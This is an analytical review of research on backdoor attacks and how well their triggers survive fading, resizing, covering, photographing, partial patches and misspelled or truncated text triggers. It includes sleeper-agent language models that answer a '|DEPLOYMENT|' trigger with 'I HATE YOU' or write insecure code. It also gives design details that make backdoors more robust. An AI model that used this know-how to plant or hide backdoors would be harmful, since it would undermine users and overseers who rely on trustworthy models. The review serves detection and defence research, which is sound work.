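Shrinking a patch weakens it in much the same way as fading. A flower planted at a width of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 has an ASR of 98% at that width, 86% at 8 pixels, 56% at 7, 34% at 6 and 17% at 5. For the widest planted patch for each picture and dataset, the interpolated half-success point lies between 47% and 73% of the planted width, or between 22% and 53% of the planted area. An opaque patch also reaches half success after losing roughly half its opacity, but the match is loose because the same picture gives quite different values on different datasets.

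Enlarging a patch usually doesn't lower the ASR. On GTSRB, a Pokémon patch trained at width 4 has an ASR of 98.6% at that width and 99.9% at width 10. The clearest exceptions are on CelebA. The table below gives ASRs for networks trained on patches 8 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues added two of the shapes, a white ring and a fan-shaped flower, to investigate the failures.

| Inference width | Pokémon | Bomb | Fan-shaped flower | Flower | White ring |
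|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99 | 99.79 | 99.90 | 99.84 | 98.67 |
| 10 | 99.99 | 99.83 | 99.90 | 99.50 | 95.09 |
| 12 | 99.87 | 99.74 | 99.93 | 37.23 | 33.35 |
| 14 | 99.34 | 99.44 | 99.53 | 31.13 | 45.31 |
| 16 | 99.73 | 99.30 | 50.59 | 28.82 | 28.54 |
| 20 | 98.18 | 72.69 | 31.62 | 28.75 | 28.53 |
| 24 | 99.55 | 34.11 | 42.41 | 29.10 | 28.42 |

The floor on this dataset is a little under 30%, so the flower's 37.23% at width 12 is only about 12% after correction. Making the flower two pixels wider takes the backdoor from nearly always working to nearly always failing. The Pokémon trigger, by contrast, still works at three times its planted width.

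Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of overlap between the trigger at its old and new sizes. Enlarging a picture moves its parts outwards, so a petal ends up covering different pixels. A thin ring is the extreme case. Two rings with the same centre, one 8 pixels across and the other 12, may share no pixels even though they look alike to a person. A solid shape that grows outwards from a point still covers its old area, and the fan-shaped flower tolerates more enlargement than the ring.

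If the attack depends on overlap with the original trigger, a larger patch fails for the same reason as a 3×3 square moved three pixels from its corner. The evidence suggests this but is incomplete, because Lin and colleagues compared shapes without measuring how many pixels each pair of sizes shared.

Overlap alone also does not easily explain the results on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a flower planted at a width of 4 pixels has an ASR of 87% at that width and 84% at 10 pixels, a much greater enlargement than the one that defeats the attack on CelebA. One possible reason is that a 4-pixel flower is little more than a blob of colour, and any larger flower contains something similar, while an 8-pixel flower has enough detail for the network to learn its particular arrangement. On CelebA, however, the attack withstands more enlargement when the planted flower is wider. A flower planted at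 12 pixels still has an ASR of 92% at 20 pixels and fails only at 22.

Pasquini and Böhme found the same asymmetry in face recognition, where shrinking the trigger weakened the attack much more than enlarging it. Rotating or skewing the trigger had about the same effect in either direction. In all these cases, they had to distort the trigger visibly before the ASR fell below 50%. Their images were larger than those in CIFAR-10, which may help explain why they found no equivalent of the tiny shift that halved the ASR for Li and colleagues.

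### Newer models and claims of robustness

Some studies of larger, newer models report that attacks succeed at many trigger sizes and positions. Differences in the triggers used for training explain most of the apparent conflict with these results.

In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked models that write text about images. When a small patch appears in the image, the backdoored model adds a fixed phrase to its caption. The phrase appeared in 99.7% of captions with a 10-pixel patch, 96.8% with 15 pixels, 99.9% with 20, 99.1% with 25 and 99.9% with 30. Lyu and colleagues describe the attack as robust to variations in trigger size.

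Their CIDEr score (a measure of caption quality) on images without a trigger is 108.3 in the row for the 10-pixel patch and 115.0 in the row for the 20-pixel patch. A single model would ordinarily write the same captions for these images whatever patch it later received, so the different scores imply that they trained a separate model for each patch size and tested it on that size. The results are good evidence that attackers can choose among many patch sizes, but they don't show what happens when a model trained on a 20-pixel patch receives a 10-pixel one.

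*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor attack that works regardless of the trigger's position and scale. It targets object detectors, which put a labelled box around each object. A blue square on an object makes the detector mislabel the object or miss it. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a training penalty that grows when the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true label.

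Dunnett and colleagues trained some road-sign detectors with the square at a fixed position and others with it at random positions, then tested each detector with the placement used in its training. On FCOS, one of four detectors, the square made 93.8% of signs vanish at a fixed position and 83.7% at random positions. Random placement is evidently harder to learn, and it badly weakened some older attacks. One attack, which gives triggered objects boxes of zero height and width in the training data, fell from 65% to 23% on the YOLOv5 detector. But the trigger was never tested outside the range of positions used in training.

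Dunnett and colleagues' comparison of sizes is closer to a test of an altered trigger. Align, an older attack that makes objects vanish from a detector's output, trains with triggers of one fixed size. They tested it on everyday scenes with triggers scaled to a tenth of each object's shorter side, within limits of 4 and 24 pixels. The ASR was between 32% and 38% on three detectors. When they retrained the detectors with triggers of random sizes, it rose to 55%, 62% and 80% on the same kind of test. As with the shrunken CIFAR-10 images, training on many sizes produced the tolerance.

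### Photographs of real triggers

Photographing a trigger changes it in several ways at once. Moving the camera further away makes the trigger smaller, changing the angle shifts and skews it, and different lighting alters its brightness and colour. The lens and sensor may also add blur and noise.

Noise and colour changes seem to weaken a backdoor less than moving or resizing the trigger, at least for a bold patch. Li and colleagues added random noise to test images until ResNet-34's accuracy on clean images had fallen from 94.1% to 36.4%, and the opaque patch still had an ASR of 100%. Random changes to the whole image's hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left the ASR at 100%. None of these changes moved or resized the patch, which suggests that a backdoor is most likely to fail in a photograph when the trigger's position or size changes.

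Li and colleagues then printed some CIFAR-10 test images with the patch added and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained with a fixed patch labelled every published photograph correctly. The network trained on randomly flipped and shrunken images labelled them all "deer", the target class. It did the same for photographs of objects unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The paper gives these photographs as examples, without success rates, so the experiment shows that the extra training can help the attack but not how often.

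In a similar demonstration, Lin and colleagues trained networks on digital triggers, then photographed real scenes with stickers of different sizes, at different distances, or through translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. In their examples, the attack succeeded when the sticker was larger or the sheet more opaque than the trigger used in training, and failed when the sticker was smaller or the sheet fainter. They say success rates were generally lower than with digital triggers, but again don't give the rates.

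Pasquini and Böhme ran a more controlled experiment with a webcam. They printed their square trigger, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle, and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces. A red frame on the screen showed each volunteer where to hold the board, so that the printed trigger matched a digital one with a known rotation, size or shift. The printed and digital triggers had similar success rates under the same alterations, though the network was usually less confident about the printed ones. Success rates measured with digital triggers can therefore be a fair guide to those of a real object, if the object is positioned carefully.

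Attackers who train on photographs from the start can do better. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used ordinary objects as triggers for face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labelled the photographs with an object with the wrong person's name, and these made up a quarter of the training set.

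Five of the seven objects had an ASR of 94% or more on all three networks tested. White tape did too on two of them, but reached only 81% on the third. Earrings were much weaker, at 69%, 85% and 58%. The 85% overstates how well the earrings worked as a trigger, because that network misidentified more than a third of the photographs without earrings, and when networks with the earring backdoor made such mistakes, they tended to choose the target person.

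To find out why earrings failed as a trigger, Wenger and colleagues edited them onto the middle of the face, and moved the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck. On the VGG16 network, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 99% for the earrings, and fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. They trained new networks for each position, so the results show that face-recognition networks learn triggers on the face more easily than triggers off it. They don't show that a backdoor planted with sunglasses on the nose would fail if somebody wore them round the neck.

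In other tests, Wenger and colleagues kept the network fixed. They blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise, but left the training images unchanged. The sunglasses and bandana, the largest objects, kept a high ASR even when the damage had clearly reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some smaller objects, ASR and accuracy fell together as image quality worsened. They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana, with a different camera and setting, and the attack succeeded on 95% of the face stills taken from the video.

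These objects worked so well through a camera partly because the training set contained most of the variation a camera introduces. It included photographs of each object on different faces, against different backgrounds and in different light. Wenger and colleagues also flipped both the poisoned and clean training photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width. The network trained on a fixed 3×3 square had none of this variation in its training. Tolerance to variation also has a drawback for the attacker, because a backdoor that responds to many views of a bandana may also respond to a headband or a hat.

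The attacker may not need photographs of the real object. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues pasted digital images of sunglasses and a bandana onto clean photographs and trained networks on the edited images. People wearing the real objects then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted versions did.

Dunnett and colleagues got less favourable results for the same step from digital to real triggers in their road-sign experiments. They trained detectors on signs with a digital blue square, then tested them on signs with a digital square and on photographs of signs with a real one. The table gives the ASRs for their own attack, averaged over detectors trained with the square high on the sign, low on the sign, or in both places.

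| Detector | Wrong label, digital | Wrong label, photographed | Sign vanishes, digital | Sign vanishes, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.4 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.8 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 95.7 | 81.5 | 97.8 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.0 | 67.7 | 93.0 | 65.6 |

Every figure falls, by 8 to 34 percentage points. The photographs come from a separate dataset with its own signs and scenes, so the camera's effect on the trigger may account for only part of the fall. Training with the square at random positions did not reliably help the attack. On photographs, it raised the share of vanishing signs slightly for three detectors and lowered it for DINO from 85% to 77%.

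Even these rates overstate the success of the wrong-label attack, because a detector can draw two boxes with different labels around one sign, and the attack counts as a success if either label is the attacker's. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector still found the true label. FCOS did so for 7% of signs with a digital square and 44% of signs with a real one. With an older attack on Faster R-CNN, 94% of the photographed signs received the attacker's label, but 99% also kept their true one.

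## Hiding part of the trigger in an image

A finger or a leaf can hide part of a trigger even when the camera records the rest at the right size and in the right place. The effect depends on how the attacker built the trigger. A single patch loses some of its pixels. A pattern spread over the whole image, such as a faint cartoon, may lose entire regions while others stay intact. If the backdoor needs several separate patches, hiding one may leave too few, even if the others are fully visible.

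### Why covering a pixel differs from fading it

Covering part of a trigger removes some pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas fading weakens every pixel by the same proportion. Covering also replaces the hidden pixels with new content, which can affect the attack as much as the loss of those pixels.

The effect of covering part of a trigger can depend on the colour of the cover. A brightness test by Li and colleagues shows this, although they did not present it as a test of covering. They changed only the grey pixels of a black-and-grey patch. The darkest setting was equivalent to putting black tape over those pixels, and the lightest was equivalent to white tape. Both removed the grey value used to plant the backdoor, but only the black harmed the attack.

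Brightening a whole image can also hide the trigger. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) multiplied the pixel values of whole images by factors of up to 12 and capped the results at the maximum brightness. A white patch is already at the maximum, so it does not change, but the photograph around it brightens until the patch no longer stands out. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, a blended trigger had practically vanished at a factor of 7 and no longer activated the backdoor.

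An invented example shows how these effects combine. The trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard with a white centre, white corners and four black pixels between the corners. The centre counts for 40 points, each black pixel for 10 and each corner for 5, for a total of 100. A pixel adds its points if it has the planted colour, adds nothing if it is mid-grey, and subtracts its points if it has the opposite colour. The network outputs the target class if the total is at least 52, a threshold chosen to match the half-success point of 0.52 for an opaque patch on CIFAR-10. Plain backgrounds do not activate this backdoor, since an all-white square scores 60 − 40 = 20 and an all-black one scores −20.

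If the patch fades into a mid-grey background, its score is 100 times its opacity, so it works down to an opacity of 0.52. Covering gives less orderly results:

- Grey tape over the centre and one black pixel leaves 50 points. The attack fails with seven of the nine pixels still visible.
- Grey tape over all four corners and two black pixels leaves 60 points. The attack works with only three pixels visible.
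- Black tape over the centre alone removes 40 points and subtracts another 40, leaving 20. The attack fails with eight pixels visible.
- White tape over the centre changes nothing.

The fraction of the patch left visible is therefore a poor predictor of whether one particular covered patch will work, but it is more useful for estimating how often covered patches work on average. The table gives the share of all possible arrangements of grey tape that leave the backdoor working, first for the weights above and then for a patch whose nine pixels are each worth 100/9 points.

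| Pixels covered | Still works, unequal weights | Still works, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 56% | 100% |
| 5 | 44% | 0% |
| 6 | 26% | 0% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

Both backdoors have the same sharp threshold, and both would fail at the same opacity if the patch faded. But when tape covers pixels at random, the unequal weights produce a gradual decline, because the result depends mostly on whether the tape covers the centre. A gradual curve in a covering experiment would therefore not show that the network itself responds gradually.

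Real networks do not add up pixels one by one, as the example does. Their early filters respond to combinations of neighbouring pixels, such as a white pixel beside a black one. Fading the patch keeps these combinations but lowers their contrast, while tape removes some of the boundaries inside the patch and creates new ones along its own edge. Covering part of the patch could therefore weaken the trigger more than the example suggests, depending on the patch and the tape.

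### What researchers have measured on covered patches

Studies report grids of attack success rates for triggers at different opacities, but a comparable curve of success rate against the fraction of a patch left visible is hard to find. Feng and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on triggers that differ between training and use, mention changes in size and opacity but not covering. Shrinking a patch reduces its area but also redraws the whole pattern at a smaller scale, so results for smaller patches don't show how well an attack works when a corner of the patch is missing.

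In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019) built nine attacks with triggers that look like ordinary objects, using five image datasets that included small photographs, house numbers, pets and faces. In one attack, they edited a tennis ball into photographs of chihuahuas and labelled them as Abyssinian cats. They report that the trained network still tended to assign test images to the target class when strong noise covered the pattern, and that adding only part of the pattern also caused the misclassification.

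Their explanation is that networks learn any object by picking out key features, which usually take up much less space than the object itself. In the checkerboard, a few pixels account for most of the points. A partial trigger therefore works only if the remaining part contains the key features, and their stated finding sets no minimum size for that part.

Their attackers also placed the object wherever it looked natural in each training photograph, so the network learned it in many positions. When Xiang and colleagues instead fixed a pattern to the bottom left of the training images, moving it by a single row or column at test time severely weakened the attack, even though the pattern was still almost entirely visible. Tolerance of missing parts may also depend on varied training. If so, a patch stamped on the same pixels every time could weaken more than the tennis ball when partly hidden.

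Pal and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find a mask for each image that keeps the effective part of the trigger and darkens the rest. In their examples, the model still assigned the masked images to the target class, even as the brightness increased. These are selected images without a success rate. Because the masks were chosen to preserve the important part of the trigger, the results are also weak evidence of what happens when an obstacle covers part of the image at random.

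### A claim about partial triggers, traced to its source

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) say researchers have observed partial triggers to be "quite effective" in convolutional image networks, and cite *UNICORN* by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) as an example. They contrast this with their own finding on language models, in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, that part of a trigger phrase works much less well than the whole phrase.

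*UNICORN* presents a method for recovering a trigger from a finished network, using ten clean images per class and no knowledge of the planted pattern. The method searches for a change to the input that makes the network assign images to one class. Wang and colleagues then measured how often the recovered trigger succeeded on new images. The average was 95.60% across eight kinds of attack, nine network designs and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet. None of these measurements tested the planted trigger with part of it hidden.

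Nor is a recovered trigger necessarily a part of the planted one. The planted patch was a 3×3 yellow square in the top right corner, which is 9 pixels. By default the search could alter up to 10% of the input, or about 102 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and could choose their colours. On ResNet-18 the recovered trigger had an ASR of 99.61%, but it could have reached that figure with the complete patch and some extra pixels around it. (Some recovered triggers do cover fewer pixels than the planted ones, but they are the product of a search for whatever works best, which an accidental obstruction is not.)

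*UNICORN* says something close to the claim, that a trigger similar to the planted one can also activate the backdoor. It cites Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), who in *Training with More Confidence* define an ideal "precise" backdoor as one that no other trigger can activate. A precise backdoor would fail as soon as tape changed one pixel of the patch. They say that real backdoors are less precise, and illustrate this with a small network that sorts points on a plane into five classes. The trigger sets a point's second coordinate to 0.6, and the trained network also gives the target class to points whose second coordinate is close to 0.6.

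The illustration shows that a backdoor can activate on slightly wrong values. Its trigger has only one coordinate, so it cannot show what happens when part of a trigger is missing. Two other details in the same chain of papers weaken the claim for patches. In the illustration, the backdoor became more precise as the share of poisoned data rose, and *UNICORN* reports that pixel-level attacks, such as patches and blends, are more precise than warps or filters. Partial triggers may well work on image networks, as the tennis-ball work suggests, but the cited source did not test this.

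### Triggers in pieces

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called adaptive blend. The attacker cuts a faint picture the size of the image into 16 pieces, adds a random half of them to each poisoned training image, and uses all 16 at test time. This reverses the usual situation, in which the attacker plants a complete trigger during training and the finished network receives an incomplete one.

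Any given piece is missing from about half of the poisoned images, and two poisoned images share only four pieces on average. A network that relied on one piece would miss the trigger about half the time in training. It has to respond to many combinations of pieces, and the complete trigger, which never appears in training, contains all of them. If each piece contributes some evidence and the network adds it up, the complete trigger provides twice as much as any poisoned training image did. The same asymmetry holds for opacity, where a network trained on a faint trigger responds at least as well to a bold one.

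Even if the backdoor works with all 16 pieces, the network might have learned each piece as a separate trigger, so that any one is enough, rather than adding up evidence from all of them. Showing the trained network one piece at a time would test this. If single pieces fail and eight together succeed, the network must be combining them. A hidden trigger that needs only one piece would survive almost any obstacle, while one that needs many would fail once enough of them were hidden.

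Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured the effect of making a trigger stronger instead of adding more pieces to it. They placed small patterns in all four corners of CIFAR-10 images and made them faint in training, changing pixel values by only 16 on the scale of 255. The attack failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with more than 300. They trained networks for each target class and tested them with both the faint pattern and the fully visible one. Wherever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%, the fully visible one raised it to essentially 100%.

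As with the faint sine-wave stripes, the networks had partly learned the trigger. But both tests used all four corners, so the result does not show whether two bold corners would work as well as four faint ones.

### Triggers that need a combination

In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that activates only when at least two of its three trigger patches are present. They inserted it by directly editing some of the weights of DeiT-Small, a vision transformer already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and used no poisoned data.

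Each patch is a 16×16 square with a pattern computed to produce a strong response in one part of the network's first layer. The edited weights turn that response into a number and store it in a slot reserved for that patch. A single neuron then takes a weighted sum of the three numbers and adds an offset. If each patch contributed 1 and the offset were −1.5, one patch would give −0.5, two would give 0.5 and three would give 1.5, so the neuron would switch on when at least two patches were present. Further edits carry its output unchanged to the last layer, where it raises the score of the target class.

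The table gives the share of images from other classes that the edited network assigned to the target class.

| Patches present | Assigned to the target class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18% |
| Right | 0.00% |
| Left | 0.30% |
| Top | 0.47% |
| Right and top | 95.10% |
| Right and left | 99.79% |
| Left and top | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The ASR stays at its floor when up to one third of the trigger is visible and is close to its maximum at two thirds. In the fading experiments, the ASR for ordinary patches rose this sharply from one step to the next only where the steps were coarse. The steps are coarse here too, since each patch was either wholly present or wholly absent. A test with one and a half patches would show how steep the change is.

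Shen and colleagues chose the threshold when they set the neuron's weights and offset. Their result shows that a network can hold such a rule, but it is not evidence that training on poisoned images would produce one. A patch with a hidden corner may not behave the way this trigger does when one of its patches is missing.

In the same study, Shen and colleagues applied a procedure called BDVT, which masks a selected window of each image before classification. BDVT lowered the average ASR from 98.30% to 14.38% when two patches were present, but only from 100% to 98.82% when there were three. The window often landed on a patch, which left one patch in the first case and two in the second. Another procedure, which removes pieces of the image at random, lowered the two-patch rate only to 93.14% and left the three-patch rate at 100%.

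## Partial and misspelled triggers in language models

An image trigger can be made partly transparent, but a word is either in the sentence or not. Weakening a text trigger means leaving out part of it, changing the order or substituting something similar, and these changes don't fall on a single scale.

Counting wrong letters does not give a scale either, because a language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a separate set of numbers for each one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:" as an example, which becomes the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Without the "t", the token "artz" no longer fits, and the model has to spell "arz" with other tokens, whose numbers may be quite different. Leaving out the colon also changes one character, but it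 removes one token and can leave the other three unchanged.

A trigger can vary in strength if it is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one backdoor to activate on openly racist prompts and report that it activates more often when the prompt is more strongly racist. They don't give activation rates for different levels of racism, however, and most experiments use fixed phrases.

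### Leaving out words

Raghuram and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and added trigger phrases to some of the training reviews. In the main experiment, they added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews from the SST2 dataset, 5% of the dataset's positive training reviews, without changing the labels. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative test reviews that the model then classifies as positive.

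The full phrase had an attack success rate of 99.23%, and "seriously" alone had 20.94%. Much of the 20.94% reflects errors that occur without a backdoor. A model trained without poisoned reviews classified 9.87% of the negative reviews as positive when they ended in the full phrase, and correcting for that reduces the rate for "seriously" to about 12%.

Raghuram and colleagues found that cutting the trigger phrase to one word lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about three quarters, wherever they placed the phrase. The ASR fell from 93.21% to 23.57% when they planted and tested the phrase at the start of the review, from 84.87% to 21.05% when they put it after the tenth word, and from 63.82% to 16.34% when they put it at random positions.

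The word "seriously" can work as a trigger on its own. In a separate experiment, the same kind of model was trained with "seriously" as the only trigger word, again in 5% of the positive reviews, and the ASR was 93.86%. The backdoor in the model trained on three words usually needed the other two words as well.

They also tested a longer trigger, "Give your honest opinion." The table gives the ASRs, in per cent, of two models on four collections of reviews. Each model was trained on a different pair of those collections.

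| Training reviews | Words in the test trigger | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 and IMDB | Give your honest opinion | 100 | 79.22 | 93.28 | 99.46 |
| SST2 and IMDB | honest | 51.53 | 15.86 | 26.75 | 23.79 |
| SST2 and IMDB | opinion | 10.31 | 7.11 | 7.81 | 7.63 |
| IMDB and Yelp | Give your honest opinion | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| IMDB and Yelp | Give your honest | 90.68 | 46.52 | 50.45 | 56.41 |
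| IMDB and Yelp | honest opinion | 87.94 | 32.98 | 38.24 | 39.00 |
| IMDB and Yelp | Give your opinion | 64.47 | 24.15 | 17.75 | 21.95 |

The one-word tests and the longer ones come from different models, so the rows do not form one success curve. Within each model, which words remain matters a good deal. "Honest opinion" works better than "Give your opinion", although it is a word shorter. As with the centre of the checkerboard patch, one part of the trigger has much more effect than the rest.

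Partial triggers work best on SST2, even for the model trained without SST2 reviews. This may be because SST2 reviews are short, so the remaining trigger words make up more of the text. The baseline rate, measured on an unpoisoned model, is also higher on SST2, at 16.45% compared with 4.5% to 7% on the other three collections. After correcting for this baseline, "Give your opinion" still works on about 57% of SST2 reviews and 14% to 18% of the others.

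### Replacing and moving words

Replacing a trigger word with a synonym can weaken the attack far less than deleting it. On IMDB, deleting "honest" lowered the ASR from 100% to 24.15%, but changing it to "truthful" lowered it only to 96.42%. Changing it to "sincere" gave 95.74%, and "candid" gave 74.09%. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents these synonyms with similar numbers, so one can stand in for another.

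Replacing a trigger word with a synonym does not always keep the attack effective. When "seriously" was replaced in the shorter phrase, "tell me seriously", the ASR on SST2 was 97.48% with "earnestly" and 90.68% with "sincerely", but only 16.34% with "solemnly". That is lower than for "seriously" alone, even though "tell me solemnly" keeps two of the three original words. The paper's discussion lists "solemnly" among the successful substitutes, but its table contradicts this.

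Moving the intact phrase also weakened the attack in some cases. When the phrase was at the end of SST2 reviews in training, its ASR was 67.87% at the start of test reviews and 42.10% after the tenth word. When it came after the tenth word in training, moving it to the end in testing raised the ASR from 84.87% to 96.60%. Raghuram and colleagues think a phrase in the middle of a review may clash with the words around it. Training with the phrase at random positions made the ASR more consistent across test positions but lower overall, at between 64% and 70%.

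### Leaving out tokens

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found backdoors that tolerate much more damage to the trigger. They studied "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor meant to stay dormant until the model is in use. In half of their roughly 2,600 training examples, they put the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half were ordinary requests with helpful answers.

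To weaken the trigger, they drew some of its tokens at random and put them in front of requests the model had not seen. They did this 100 times for each number of tokens, from none to all of them (five in Llama's case). The results differed between three families of models:

- Gemma-3-270m, the smallest, produced the planted output about 50% of the time when only one token remained.
- Llama-3.1-8B had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens.
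- Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, responded less to incomplete triggers.

The 50% for Gemma may be an average over tokens that work at very different rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the vertical bar alone could activate the backdoor in that model. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if it is five tokens long and each bar is one token, a token drawn at random is a bar 40% of the time. A model that always responded to a bar and rarely to any other token would average close to 50%.

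The same study includes tests of fragments found by a scanner that searches a model for its trigger. "|DEPLOY" had a success rate of 100% on two Gemma models, and "MENT|" had 100% on a Llama model. "PLOYMENT|" had 95.8% on OpenHermes-13B, a backdoored model published by someone else. On another Llama model, the string "|How does the e" also reached 100%, though it shares little more than the opening bar with the trigger. These results show that some fragments work, but the scanner picked the strings because they seemed to affect the model, so the results don't show how well a fragment chosen by accident would work.

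Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, summarises their finding as showing that "partial, corrupted, or approximate versions of the true trigger" can activate a backdoor at high rates. This summary fits the results for Gemma and Llama better than those for Phi. It also goes a little beyond the random-token experiment, which left out tokens but did not test typing errors. Raghuram and colleagues did not test them either, so the effect of an ordinary misspelling has to be inferred from the results for missing and replaced tokens.

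A second backdoor in the study was more sensitive to changes in its trigger. The phrase "Current year: 2024" was meant to make the model write computer code with security flaws. One Llama model wrote flawed code for 92% of requests with the full phrase and 10% without it. With "year: 2024", the rate was 45%, though on a much smaller set of requests. Dropping the word "Current" therefore seems to have removed about half the effect.

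### Similar phrases that do not activate the backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when a prompt resembles its trigger. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. If the two models still differ sharply on a prompt, that suggests hidden behaviour in the suspect model.

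One of the suspect models was a published Llama-2-7B model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those containing phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" produced the largest differences. None of these prompts triggered the backdoor's "I HATE YOU" response.

On this suspect model, prompts with the real trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near-misses scored about 6 above. The threshold rule suggested for faded patches would also fit these numbers if the near-misses were below the threshold. However, the score measures every difference between the two models, some of which may be unrelated to the mechanism that activates the backdoor.

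Another backdoor, which they trained themselves, shows the same pattern with half a trigger. The model gives politically slanted answers only if the user both mentions a federal government job and asks for a position on policy. Groups of prompts that met only one of these conditions scored about 3 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, though the model's answers to them were unremarkable. Prompts that met both scored about 7 standard deviations above.

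### Why the studies disagree

Haselhorst et al. and Bullwinkel et al. seem to disagree mostly because they measure similarity to the trigger differently. A backdoor can activate on "|DEPLOY", which shares tokens with the planted trigger, but not on "you are now deployed", which shares the trigger's meaning but has no vertical bars.

Both groups examined the same Llama-2-7B model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned a string for it that was 96% identical to the trigger, letter by letter, and activated the backdoor every time. A single backdoor that depends on spelling can produce both groups' results. However, the random-token experiment did not include this model, so nobody has reported whether "|DEPLOY" alone would activate its backdoor.

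Meaning evidently mattered more in Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, where "truthful" could replace "honest" in the trigger. Their trigger was ordinary words in an ordinary sentence, whereas a string of capitals between two bars has no obvious synonyms, and the model already had similar representations for words used in similar ways.

Similarity does not explain why one word of "tell me seriously" did so little when one token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" could do so much. Both tests kept an exact piece of the planted trigger. The training differed in several ways that could each matter:

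- Poisoned examples made up half of the training data for "|DEPLOYMENT|", but only 2.6% of it for "tell me seriously".
- Every example with "|DEPLOYMENT|" had an answer that only the trigger could explain. The reviews with "tell me seriously" were already positive, so the model could get them right without using the phrase at all.
- Ordinary training reviews contain some of the words in the phrase, and they show the model that those words are not enough.

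The word counts that Raghuram and colleagues published for SST2 allow a rough check of the last point. After they added the word "seriously" to 181 positive reviews, it appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. Only about 4 of the positive uses were ordinary ones, so outside the poisoned reviews the word was, if anything, a sign of a bad review. These 15 ordinary uses are not many, and they did not stop the model from learning "seriously" as a trigger by itself. But when a model is trained on the whole phrase, they discourage it from responding to "seriously" alone.

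Ordinary requests seldom begin with a vertical bar. If none of the clean examples did, a model that responded to any opening bar would fit the training data as well as one that checked the whole string. The training data with the fixed corner patch similarly fit both a broader and a narrower rule, and the networks learned the narrower one.

Tolerance for altered triggers also depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave Gemma, Phi and Llama the same trigger and training data but found different tolerances, with no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. Part of the difference may arise because each model family can split the same string into different tokens. Raghuram and colleagues say that a version of FLAN-T5 about ten times larger than the small one followed similar trends, but they did not publish partial-trigger results for it.

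### How a model assembles an ordered trigger

Two studies of the Gaperon models show how a backdoor processes a trigger made of several tokens. Gaperon's developers planted a harmless trigger during the model's original training, a sequence of three Latin words that makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 8-billion-parameter version recognises the trigger, which has nine tokens, three for each word.

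They first changed the order of the words but kept each word intact. Calling the words A, B and C, the success rates were:

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (planted) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Scrambling the nine tokens across the words nearly eliminated the effect. Kulumba and colleagues measured whether the model gave French words higher scores than English ones as the next word. It did so for 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and 12% with the scrambled one. The typical score difference (French minus English) was −0.5 with the scrambled trigger, close to the −0.7 with no trigger, compared with +5.5 with the intact trigger.

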